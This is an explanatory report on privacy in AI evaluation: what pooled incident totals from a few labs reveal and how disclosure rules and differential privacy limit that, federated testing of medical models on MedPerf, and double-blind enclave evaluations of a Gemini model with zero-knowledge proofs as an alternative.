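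If all the labs' numbers are independent and come from the same normal distribution, learning the total multiplies the attacker's margin of error for the target's number by √(*n*/(*n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of spectators (labs that are neither attacking nor targeted). In a pool of six labs, one curious lab faces four spectators, so its margin of error shrinks by about 11%. It shrinks by about 13% if two labs collude and by about 29% if four do.

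Baccarini and colleagues measured how much a total reveals about one member's input as a loss of entropy, or uncertainty. For numbers like salaries, keeping the loss below 5% took at least five spectators (members other than the target and the attacker), and keeping it below 1% took 24. Six labs would just meet the 5% limit if the attacker were an outsider, but would just miss it if the attacker were one of the six, because that leaves only four spectators.

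This is fairly reassuring, but it describes an average case. Numbers near the ends of the possible range have less protection than those in the middle, and if the total is zero, everyone knows that every lab had zero. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the members. If two of the six labs have already published their incident counts, anyone can subtract those from the total too.

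### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose six labs report a total of 40 incidents for last year. A seventh lab joins, and the pool recalculates the total for the same year as 52. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the new lab had 12 incidents. If the second total covers a different year, the other labs' counts will have changed too, so the difference is only an estimate of the new lab's count, though it may be a good one if the other counts are steady.

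Breakdowns create the same problem. If a pool publishes one total for all six labs and another for the five that use a particular safeguard, subtracting gives the sixth lab's number.

Totals can reveal one member's result even when no two of them differ by a single member. Suppose three labs publish a total for each pair: 13 for Labs A and B, 6 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. Adding the first two totals gives 19, which counts Lab A twice and the others once. Subtracting the third total leaves 8, which is twice Lab A's result, so Lab A had 4. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes this weakness in the training of shared models, where different devices take part in each round. Each round is secure by itself, but a server that knows which devices took part in each one may be able to reconstruct a single device's contribution.

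A member can't always protect itself by staying out of the second calculation. If everyone else takes part again with the same numbers, the difference between the two totals reveals the absent member's number. Baccarini and colleagues found that repeating a calculation is safest when about half of the other contributors are new. The second run then reveals about 30% as much information as the first. Six frontier developers can't replace half their group, so they would do better not to repeat a calculation. They could put corrections into the next year's figures and admit new members several at a time.

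### Combining many results

A pool that publishes many statistics about the same few members gives an attacker much more information. The SCRAM study of 25 American firms produced 161 numbers. For each of 22 security controls, it gave the average rating, the number of firms at each of four levels, the number of failures and their cost. The other seven numbers described incidents and losses overall.

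In a 2024 master's thesis at MIT, Magrefty used linear programming to show that SCRAM's results revealed sensitive information about individual participants. The method treats each hidden number as an unknown and each published result as an equation or a limit. A computer then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each unknown. If the two are close, the results have exposed that number, even though nobody broke the encryption.

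A reader can work out some of what a total reveals by hand. Reynolds and colleagues report that failures to deploy multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity at login) accounted for $15,000 of the 25 firms' losses. Because the study split each loss equally among up to five failed controls, any incident that a firm blamed partly on this one cost at most five times that, or $75,000. Someone who had heard about such a break-in would then know the most it could have cost, although the total doesn't identify the firm.

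To see how quickly the possibilities narrow, suppose six labs had 2, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 19 incidents, and everyone knows that none had more than 20. The pool publishes three results, one after another:

| Published result | Possible values of the highest count |
|---|---|
| The total is 40 | 7 to 20 |
| Four labs had 0–4 incidents, one had 5–9 and one had 10–20 | 15 to 20 |
| The squares of the counts add up to 470 | 19 |

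The first result shows that the highest count is at least 7, because six labs with 6 incidents each would have only 36 in total. The second shows that the four lowest labs had at most 16 between them and the next had at most 9, which leaves at least 15 for the highest. Members need the third result only to calculate a standard deviation. It gives a nonlinear equation, but a computer can easily try every combination, and only one fits all three results, so the pool has unintentionally published all six counts.

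Readers still don't know which lab had 19 incidents. The labs may be able to guess, since each can rule itself out and probably knows which rival has the most users.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Magrefty proposed two techniques for small pools. One converts each member's number into yes-or-no questions, such as "Did you have more than five incidents?", which members answer by randomized response. Survey researchers have long used this method for sensitive questions, as *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) explains.

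In a simple version, each lab gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A lab that answers yes can always claim that its answer was due to chance. The odds are known, so the pooled result can be corrected for them. If *y* of *n* members answer yes, the best estimate of the true number of yeses is 2*y* − *n*/2.

With six labs, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.1, which is large for a number between 0 and 6. In the example, two labs had more than five incidents, but the estimate can't equal 2, because 2*y* − 3 is always odd. With 100 hospitals, the standard deviation is about 8.7, or 9% of the members, and the estimate starts to be useful.

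Magrefty's other technique groups similar values into clusters and publishes only summary statistics for each. The six labs might form one cluster of 2, 3, 4 and 4 incidents, with an average of 3.25, and another of 8 and 19, with an average of 13.5. This preserves the total and shows that most labs had few incidents and two had many, but it conceals how many the worst lab had. The lab with 8 can still work out that number by doubling 13.5 and subtracting its own. Clusters of three would be safer, but they would put a lab with 4 incidents in the same group as the one with 19.

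Magrefty considers both techniques a reasonable balance between privacy and accuracy. In *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) had already developed another method, deniable privacy, for SCRAM's counts because the platform had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

### The rules of statistical offices

National statistical offices have the same difficulty with business surveys, in which one figure may cover only two or three companies. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on the subject, explains that if a company realizes a competitor could work out its turnover from a published table, it may refuse to answer the next survey, or give false figures if the survey is compulsory.

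Offices therefore test figures before publishing them. Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, set out the rules used in Ireland:

- Under the minimum frequency rule, a figure needs a certain number of contributors, and three is a common minimum.
- Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, the *n* largest contributors may not account for more than *k* percent of the total.
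- Under the *p*% rule, no contributor may be able to estimate another's number to within *p* percent.

The greatest danger under the *p*% rule is usually that the second-largest contributor will estimate the largest one's number by subtracting its own from the total and assuming the rest belongs to the largest. In the example, the lab with 8 incidents would get 32, which is 68% more than the true 19, so the total would pass a 10% rule. But if the other four labs had reported 0, 0, 0 and 1, the total would be 28 and the estimate would be 20, only 5% too high, so the total would fail. Counting members isn't enough to prevent this, because the pool would still have six contributors, twice the common minimum.

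*Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018) shows that the dominance rule also limits how accurate such an estimate can be. If the largest contributor has at most 75% of the total, anyone who guesses that it contributed everything will overestimate its share by at least a third. The old antitrust safety zone was stricter, since it required at least five contributors, each with no more than 25% of the total. The six labs would have failed it because one had 47.5% of the incidents.

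When a figure fails, the office leaves it out and often has to leave out others too. Suppose the 40 incidents consist of 22 break-ins, 15 data leaks and 3 cases of deception, and all three deceptions happened at one lab. If the pool hides only the 3, readers can recover it by subtracting 22 and 15 from 40, so the pool also has to hide another category or the total. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* calls this complementary suppression. A national office with thousands of figures can leave some out and still have many to publish, but a pool of six might have few left.

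These rules are also awkward to apply when nobody can see the inputs. Members could test for dominance inside the secure computation and publish the total only if it passed. But Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy point out in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology* that refusing to publish also reveals information. If the total failed the test, all six labs would learn that one of them had most of the incidents, and five would know it was someone else.

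### Adding noise to protect a whole organization

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows. The pool adds random noise to a result before publishing it, so the published figure would have been almost as likely if any one member's data had been different. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much the likelihood can change: no published figure may be more than *e*^ε times as likely with one version of a member's data as with another.

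When epsilon is 1, this factor is about 2.7. Suppose someone thinks Lab A is equally likely to have had no incidents or 20. Even if they know every other lab's count, they can be at most 73% sure of either after seeing the published figure.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. The width of the distribution, called its scale, is the most that one member could change the result, divided by epsilon. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. If each member can report at most 20 incidents and epsilon is 1, the scale is 20 and the standard deviation is about 28. In 95% of cases, the noise is less than 60 in either direction.

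| Pool | True total | Standard deviation of the noise | Where the published total falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six labs | 40 | 28 (71% of the total) | −20 to 100 |
| 100 hospitals | 667 | 28 (4% of the total) | 607 to 727 |

Members of both pools have the same average number of incidents. The noise is also the same, because one lab or hospital can change its pool's total by 20. This noise obscures the labs' total but barely affects the hospitals'.

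The labs could reduce the noise by lowering the limit on what each may report. With a limit of 5, the standard deviation falls to 7. However, the labs with 8 and 19 incidents would then each report 5, and the total before noise would be 23 instead of 40. Most of the missing incidents would come from the lab with 19, which the others most need to know about.

They could also choose a larger epsilon. Clark and colleagues consider firms that report what share of their computers have the latest security update. With an epsilon of 1, the published average is within three percentage points of the true average 95% of the time if 100 firms report, but only within 30 points if ten do. Raising epsilon to 10 restores the three-point accuracy for ten firms, but someone who knows nine of the figures can then make a very good guess at the tenth.

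Each additional result also uses up some of the protection. If a pool divides an epsilon of 1 equally among four totals, each total needs four times as much noise as it would with the full epsilon.

### Noise that hides only one incident

A pool can use the same method to hide a single incident instead of a whole organization. One incident changes the total by 1, so with an epsilon of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The labs' published total would usually fall between 37 and 43, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

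This protects a patient whose case is in a hospital's count, because nobody can tell from the total whether it included that case. It does little to hide the count of the lab with 19 incidents. The guarantee weakens with each incident it has to cover, so the factor of 2.7 for one incident becomes *e*¹⁹, or about 178 million, for 19. If the other five labs shared their counts, they could subtract their 21 incidents from the total and conclude that the sixth probably had between 16 and 22. A developer joining a pool that advertises "differential privacy with an epsilon of 1" should ask whether the guarantee covers a single incident or the company's entire count.

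Neither version prevents harm from the result itself, because differential privacy is designed to limit only what a firm risks by contributing its own data. If the average share of updated computers is close to zero, every firm in the pool looks bad, and so do similar firms outside it. Clark and colleagues note that companies may also fear that industry-wide figures will strengthen the case for regulation.

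### What a pool of six can still do

In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, another version of their paper, Clark and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions may be the most important part of a pool's strategy. One of their alternatives to an average is a count of the firms past a certain threshold. Firms on the wrong side of it can say that they only just missed. Two of the six labs had more than five incidents, and nobody can tell from that count that one of them had 19, but this also means the pool doesn't learn it. Noise that protected a whole lab would still have a standard deviation of 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the pool would probably have to publish the count without noise.

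The labs could reveal even less by asking only a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total exceeded 30. This would be useful if they had agreed beforehand what to do after a yes, such as hold a joint review. If the five labs with 21 incidents combined their counts, they could still work out from a yes that the sixth had at least 10, but the total would have revealed its exact count.

A total reveals just as much when it is published late, but the information can be less useful to a rival. By the time a yearly figure comes out, a developer may have replaced the model that caused most of its incidents.

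The members should also agree on a complete list of questions before anyone submits data, and refuse to add more later, however harmless they look. They can test the list by inventing plausible counts and running an analysis like Magrefty's on the results. In the earlier example, this would have shown that publishing the squares exposed all six counts. The test needs no noise and little computing.

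Adding members makes a total reveal less about each one, as long as the new members' numbers resemble the ones that need hiding. In the SCRAM study, only three of the 25 firms had losses, so each of those three could work out the combined losses of the other two. Adding 94 small companies with no incidents to the six labs would bring the pool to 100 members, but the total would still be 40 incidents, 19 of them from the same lab. Frontier developers have very few peers of a similar size, unlike hospitals, which can find many.

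## How do hospitals test a shared model without sharing patient data?

Hospitals can each test the same AI model on their own patients' data, using the same code, and share only the scores. In 2023, MLCommons, a consortium with members from technology companies and universities, launched MedPerf, a platform for this kind of federated evaluation.

Testing a shared model at several hospitals is useful because it can work well at one and badly at another with different scanners or patients. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that one model was 95% accurate at one institution but only 63% accurate at another.

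### From a benchmark to a score

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes four roles. A benchmark committee, which can include clinicians, regulators and patients' groups, decides what to test and how. Data owners, usually hospitals, hold the patient records. Model owners are researchers or companies that want a score for their model. The platform provider runs the server that coordinates the others.

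The code travels in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run on different computers. One container prepares the data, another holds the model and a third calculates the scores. A test goes through these steps:

1. The committee defines the medical task, which patients to include, how experts should label their records and how to score the model. It registers this benchmark on the server, and a MedPerf administrator approves it. At this stage users can see a description, an example model and some sample data that is either public or artificial.
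2. Each hospital runs the preparation code on its own records and labels them. If the hospital consents, the server receives summary statistics about the dataset, but never the records. The committee then decides whether to accept the dataset.
3. Each model owner packages its model, checks that it runs with the benchmark and asks the committee to accept it. The container goes into an online registry. The server stores only directions for finding it and a hash that lets a hospital check that it has received the right model.
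4. The hospital downloads the model, reviews it and approves the run. The model's predictions stay on the hospital's machine, where the scoring code compares them with the experts' labels.
5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them. The server collects the scores from all the hospitals, and the committee sets the rules on who else may see them. Model owners can see the results for their own models.

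The hospital never sees another hospital's records, but it does get a copy of the model, while the model's owner gets only scores.

A malicious model could try to send patient records back to its owner. To prevent this, *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) calls for blocking new code from the network and restricting which files it can open. Standard terms also forbid participants from reverse-engineering a model or extracting its training data. These terms are meant to replace individually negotiated data agreements, which often take several months.

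### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

Two of MedPerf's first four pilots, on outlining brain tumours and pancreases, used public scans, with each "data owner" representing one public source. A third, on recognizing the stages of an operation from video, included private recordings, and a fourth tested the platform in the cloud. Participants in the pilots and a larger competition told Karargyris and colleagues that the instructions lacked detail and the error messages were unhelpful. Administrators also had so little information about the datasets that they had to check by hand whether each one suited a model.

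The larger competition was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models outline glioblastomas, an aggressive type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 round, which had 2,625 test cases at 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the 41 models were new entries, and the other 36 came from an earlier competition.

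The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines. If each outline covers 100 points of the scan and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. Two experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

The top-ranked model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions but lower at several. The model also failed on individual patients, even at some institutions that had contributed other scans to its training data. The best models scored about the same at any given institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among them would probably learn more by testing any one of them on its own patients than by studying the ranking.

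Getting the software to work everywhere took several weeks. The organizers began with a few institutions, then had every institution run a reference model before the real test. They fixed problems remotely using log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, a common container format, so the organizers converted the models to another format. Some older models still didn't run on certain graphics processors. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organizers left four institutions out of the ranking.

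The computing was much less trouble. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

A second study, FeTS 2.0, covers patients who have already had surgery or other treatment. By August 2024, 51 institutions had registered data for it, according to MLCommons. Researchers trained a model on 10,208 scans from 53 sites, then used MedPerf to test it on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. MLCommons' account of the test gives no scores, though in it the lead researcher praises a new web interface that let the sites work without live support.

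*Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* reports that the best method in the FeTS Challenge 2024 had average Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76, depending on the part of the tumour. That competition compared ways of training a model jointly, so the lower scores don't mean that the 2022 models have got worse.

### Hiding the model as well

If a company entered a commercial model in a test like FeTS, it would have 32 copies of its product on machines it doesn't control. The standard terms forbid misuse, but the company might never find out if someone broke them. A copied model could also harm patients whose records were used to train it, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from it.

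In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues listed protection for models as still in development. They also suggested using MedPerf for models available only as an online service, such as GPT-4. The model would stay with its owner, but hospitals would have to send patient data to the service and rely on the provider's promise to follow privacy law.

Cryptography can protect both the patient data and the model. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) tested a model for reading chest X-rays with secure two-party computation, using software from Microsoft's EzPC project. One machine held the images and the other held the model's weights. The two machines ran the model together by exchanging data that looked random, so the model's owner learned nothing about the images and the hospital learned nothing about the weights beyond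 what the predictions revealed.

The test used 668 American images and 481 from six hospitals and imaging centres in India. The researchers measured the probability that the model would give a patient with a condition a higher score than a patient without it. This probability averaged 0.89 for the American images and 0.90 for the Indian ones, both with and without the cryptography.

However, each image took 15 minutes instead of 0.3 seconds, about 3,000 times as long, and the machines exchanged 60 gigabytes of data for each 0.3-megabyte image. According to Microsoft's *EzPC*, processing the Indian images took five days and cost less than $100, but could have taken 15 minutes if they had all been run in parallel.

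Soin and colleagues argue that this might still be faster than ordinary testing, because the legal agreements can take months. That is plausible for a few hundred X-rays, although they didn't compare the two, and a hospital's lawyers might also take a while to approve unfamiliar cryptography. The method would be much harder to use for FeTS. At the same speed, running 41 models on 2,625 cases would take one pair of machines about three years and generate more than six million gigabytes of traffic. MRI scans would probably take even longer because they are three-dimensional.

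These timings are five years old, so they are a poor guide to today's best methods, but hiding a calculation can still be very slow. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a single encrypted example took 1.86 hours on a powerful graphics processor. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier timings because the system analysed genetic data and used homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers. The system also couldn't stop a determined user from recovering the model's weights.

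MLCommons has turned to hardware instead. Since August 2026, MedPerf has been able to run in secure enclaves on Google's cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Mitchell reports that neither the participants nor Google can see the data or the model during the test. Researchers in the FeTS project are already using the enclaves.

Patient records now go to Google's machines in encrypted form, which gives up part of MedPerf's original appeal, that records never left the hospital. MLCommons has also proposed a version in which the enclave can be in the hospital itself, with a digital contract controlling which tests may use the data.

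### Who checks the hospital?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) describes a workshop where Bennett Hillenbrand of MLCommons named three interests that conflict in these tests: patients' privacy, the model owner's intellectual property and the integrity of the benchmark. Enclaves mainly help with the first two. The benchmark's integrity also depends on labels that outsiders can't see and on which patients the hospital chose.

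After the FeTS challenge, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 cases with the organizers, fewer than half of the total. One organizer reviewed them and found major labelling errors in 125, or about 10%. Some outlines were empty or very inaccurate, and some scans were duplicates. Experts had also confused blood and tumour, which can look alike on a scan, in 43 cases.

Leaving out the bad cases didn't change the results significantly. This is limited reassurance, because the training data contained some of the same mistakes, and a model that had learned them could score well by repeating them. The organizers had also asked many of the institutions to correct outlines drawn by AI models. If an expert changed an outline very little, the finished label would favour competing models similar to the ones that drew it.

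Hospitals can look for bad labels without sharing them. Zenk and colleagues ranked cases by how closely a leading model agreed with the expert's label. The lowest fifth, about 240 cases, contained 68 of the 125 major labeling errors. A hospital could run the same check itself and have its experts review its lowest fifth. In the study, this would have missed the other 57 errors, and the check is least likely to catch mistakes that the model also makes.

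MLCommons found uneven labelling in FeTS 2.0 as well, and has considered having a central group of experts label the scans remotely. It also calls data preparation a major bottleneck. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf has no complete system for translating between hospitals' data formats and terms, so each benchmark needs its own preparation code.

Small hospitals have a privacy problem even if they upload only scores. Suppose one tests a cancer detector on four patients and reports 100% accuracy, then adds a fifth patient and reports 80%. The model must have been wrong about the new patient. If it nearly always answers "no cancer", that patient probably has cancer. If one radiologist labelled every scan at a hospital, a low score there may also look like that person's fault.

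The published FeTS results include a separate score for each patient, grouped by numbered institution. This seems reasonable because the accuracy of a tumour outline reveals very little about a patient. For models that make diagnoses, the committee should probably require each score to cover a minimum number of patients. More privacy also makes failures harder to explain. Zenk and colleagues could learn less about why models failed because they had little information about the patients and scanners behind the test scans.

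Hospitals can also influence a model's score by choosing which patients to include. Suppose a model is correct for 80 of 100 patients. If the hospital leaves out 15 patients with blurry scans, and these include 12 of the model's 20 mistakes, the accuracy rises to 77 out of 85, or 91%. The hospital may have done this in good faith, because blurry scans are often sensible to exclude. But doctors will still encounter them when they use the model.

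If the result is still embarrassing, the hospital can decline to upload it. MedPerf records which datasets and models belong to a benchmark, so a missing score leaves a visible gap, as it did in the FeTS results. But the gap doesn't show whether the hospital withheld the score or couldn't produce it because of an incompatible graphics processor.

Registering a hash of the dataset makes it harder to drop patients after seeing the score. But a hospital with its own copy of the model could test it first and register only the patients whose results it liked. A stricter committee could require the hospital to include every eligible patient between two dates and have an auditor compare the number of patients included with the hospital's records.

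Most hospitals have little reason to cheat in favor of somebody else's model, since they want to know whether it will work on their own patients. They have more reason to cheat if they helped develop the model or have already paid for it.

### What AI developers could borrow

MedPerf suits organizations that use the same model. For example, if several hospitals used the same chatbot to summarize patients' notes, each could test it on its own notes and report how often it left out an allergy. But frontier developers have rival models, and each would have the strongest reason to make its own look good.

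Developers could still copy much of the practical work. They could all use the same packaged test code and start with a reference model, as the FeTS institutions did. A public list of planned tests would also show which scores were missing.

Sending the model to whoever holds the test data is much less realistic for frontier AI developers. A frontier model's weights are worth far more than a tumour model's, and someone with a copy could also remove its safeguards. Developers could instead download tests from one another or from a national institute, run them on their own machines and return the scores. But the questions might end up in their training data, and developers could withhold their own bad scores. They would have a reason to, since a developer that reports a bad safety score may lose customers, whereas a hospital loses little by reporting that a vendor's model is only 63% accurate.

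A test that hides the questions and the model would deal with the first of these problems. Google DeepMind (2026) announced one in August for a Gemini Flash Lite model, with MLCommons among its partners. Developers could still choose which models to submit, and could withhold the scores unless they had agreed beforehand to publish them.

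## Can a secret benchmark be run on a secret model?

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the test questions. Ordinary tests expose one or the other. If the evaluator uses the developer's online service, it has to send its questions in readable form and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. If it runs the model itself, it needs a copy of the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

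Both sides could rely on a trusted third party. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, developers volunteer their models and the agency tests them on hidden data in a closed-off environment. A secure enclave can replace the third party, as long as both sides can check what it does.

### How an enclave protects two parties from each other

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that it creates each time the enclave starts. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An employee of the cloud company who removed the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data.

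Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer. Both parties therefore check the software before they send anything:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. This is called measurement, and it covers everything from the firmware to the test program.
2. The chip signs the hashes, which produces the attestation. It includes a random number that the checking party has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. It also includes a new encryption key from inside the enclave, so the party can encrypt its data for that enclave alone.
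3. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and sends its data only if they all match.

A hash identifies the program the enclave is running but does not show what the program does. To find that out, the parties need public source code and reproducible builds, which means that everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can read the code, compile it and compare the hashes, or ask an auditor to. If someone has swapped the program, one honest person can expose the swap by compiling the code and publishing a hash that differs from the enclave's.

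The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the lowest layer of software on the chip is secret. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude. Researchers have found ways to get secrets out of earlier enclaves, for example by causing faults in the chip or measuring side effects of its computation.

### Hiding some of the code

So far this assumes that both parties can read all the code. But a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

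Trask and colleagues' solution relies on language models being built from simple, publicly known operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers. The developer keeps secret how it combines them. It can therefore black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts, and the evaluator receives an attestation that they passed. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way, but its list must also exclude functions that would reveal the weights.

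The list limits which functions the hidden code can call, but not what it computes with them. A developer could still run a safer model than the one it sells, using only ordinary arithmetic. To rule this out, the enclave would have to hash the weights, and somebody would have to compare the result with a hash of the model customers use.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that manages these steps. One party rents the enclave, but its only special control is the ability to switch the enclave off. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or questions so that the other can write compatible code. Both then upload the real versions and review each other's code, with the secret parts redacted. The enclave runs the test only after both approve, and it sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

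### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for one of Anthropic's, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip in Microsoft's cloud.

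Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the human steps took about 96% of the time, even though everyone was on the same call. Participants wanted a simpler sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the trial also did not hide any code, so the institute could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

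### Gemini and the reserved prompts

The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two evaluators in turn tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

The first was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that promotes frontier AI auditing and runs pilots but doesn't aim to be the auditor itself. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark of how often a model responds harmfully to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. For the pilot, AVERI drew on a reserve of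 prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Google sent the model's weights over an encrypted connection to an enclave in its own cloud, which ran on an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts and later decrypted the answers, which its staff graded. The second evaluator, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google did not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers, and that the evaluators did not see the weights.

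In the paper's general design, only summary figures leave the enclave, but AVERI received the answers themselves. With one developer, this is an advantage because people can catch mistakes an automatic grader would miss.

The paper doesn't report any scores, so readers can't tell from the pilot how safe the model is. The paper also doesn't compare the model's answers with those from an ordinary test. Google could have run AILuminate's public practice prompts both inside the enclave and through its normal service to check whether the enclave changed the model's behaviour.

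Even a published score would have been hard to compare with other AILuminate results. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the benchmark normally uses a set of AI models to decide which answers break its rules, but AVERI used its own staff. The paper also gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. MLCommons warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading.

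### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues describe several gaps in the protection. Google's model relied on some proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work for a pilot. As a result, neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved list could cover all the code. Google told AVERI about this and AVERI accepted it, but AVERI had to trust that the unseen code wouldn't copy the prompts, or that the surrounding software would stop them from getting out.

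The operating system had a similar problem. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But nobody else can reproduce the exact files, because building them requires private signing keys.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Normally, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to see a customer's data, and it has little reason to. That protection is less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model being tested and helps to vouch for the enclave. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect because Microsoft provided the cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia verified the enclave, and neither had a model in the test. Google could use a similar arrangement next time, but it would have to send its weights to a competitor's cloud.

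Even with these gaps, the pilot protected the prompts better than a promise not to log them would have. Accidental copying is probably a bigger danger than deliberate theft by people at Google, and the prompts never passed through the ordinary systems where they could be copied by accident. The evaluators can also reuse the prompts on the next model. A government institute with dangerous questions about biological weapons should still ask for the missing checks before running them, because it also has to worry about theft.

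The paper gives the slowdown as less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the pilot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested the same kind of chip with Intel's enclave technology and found that throughput was 11.5% to 20.2% lower when a model handled several requests at once. On Nvidia's newer B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. None of these losses would matter much for a benchmark. If throughput fell by 20%, a ten-hour test would take 12.5 hours.

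Larger models are harder to test because they don't fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would take at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal proprietary details.

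Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review, not computing. Developers can also refuse to take part. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's deployments up to then had let the model's owner reject any research question, and suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important ones. Enclaves make it harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy, but a developer that expects a bad score has other reasons to refuse.

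### Can a developer prove its score without an enclave?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer can use one to show that an answer came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer to the question. The evaluator checks the proof and grades the answer. If the answers also have to stay secret, the developer needs another proof that the grading program ran correctly.

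These proofs rely on mathematics, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chip or a cloud company. But the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model itself. The method therefore suits public questions, or secret ones the evaluator is willing to use only once.

Proofs used to be far too slow for a benchmark. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) gives proving times per parameter per token of 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM and 0.56 picoseconds for FlashProve, a newer system, though part of the improvement comes from better chips.

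Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a benchmark has 12,000 prompts that average 500 tokens with their answers, or six million tokens in total. The proofs would take about 210 days on one machine at zkLLM's rate and about four days at FlashProve's, which a developer could easily manage. Longer texts would take more time per token, because attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others, would make up more of the work. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves small models one layer at a time, also identifies attention as the bottleneck.

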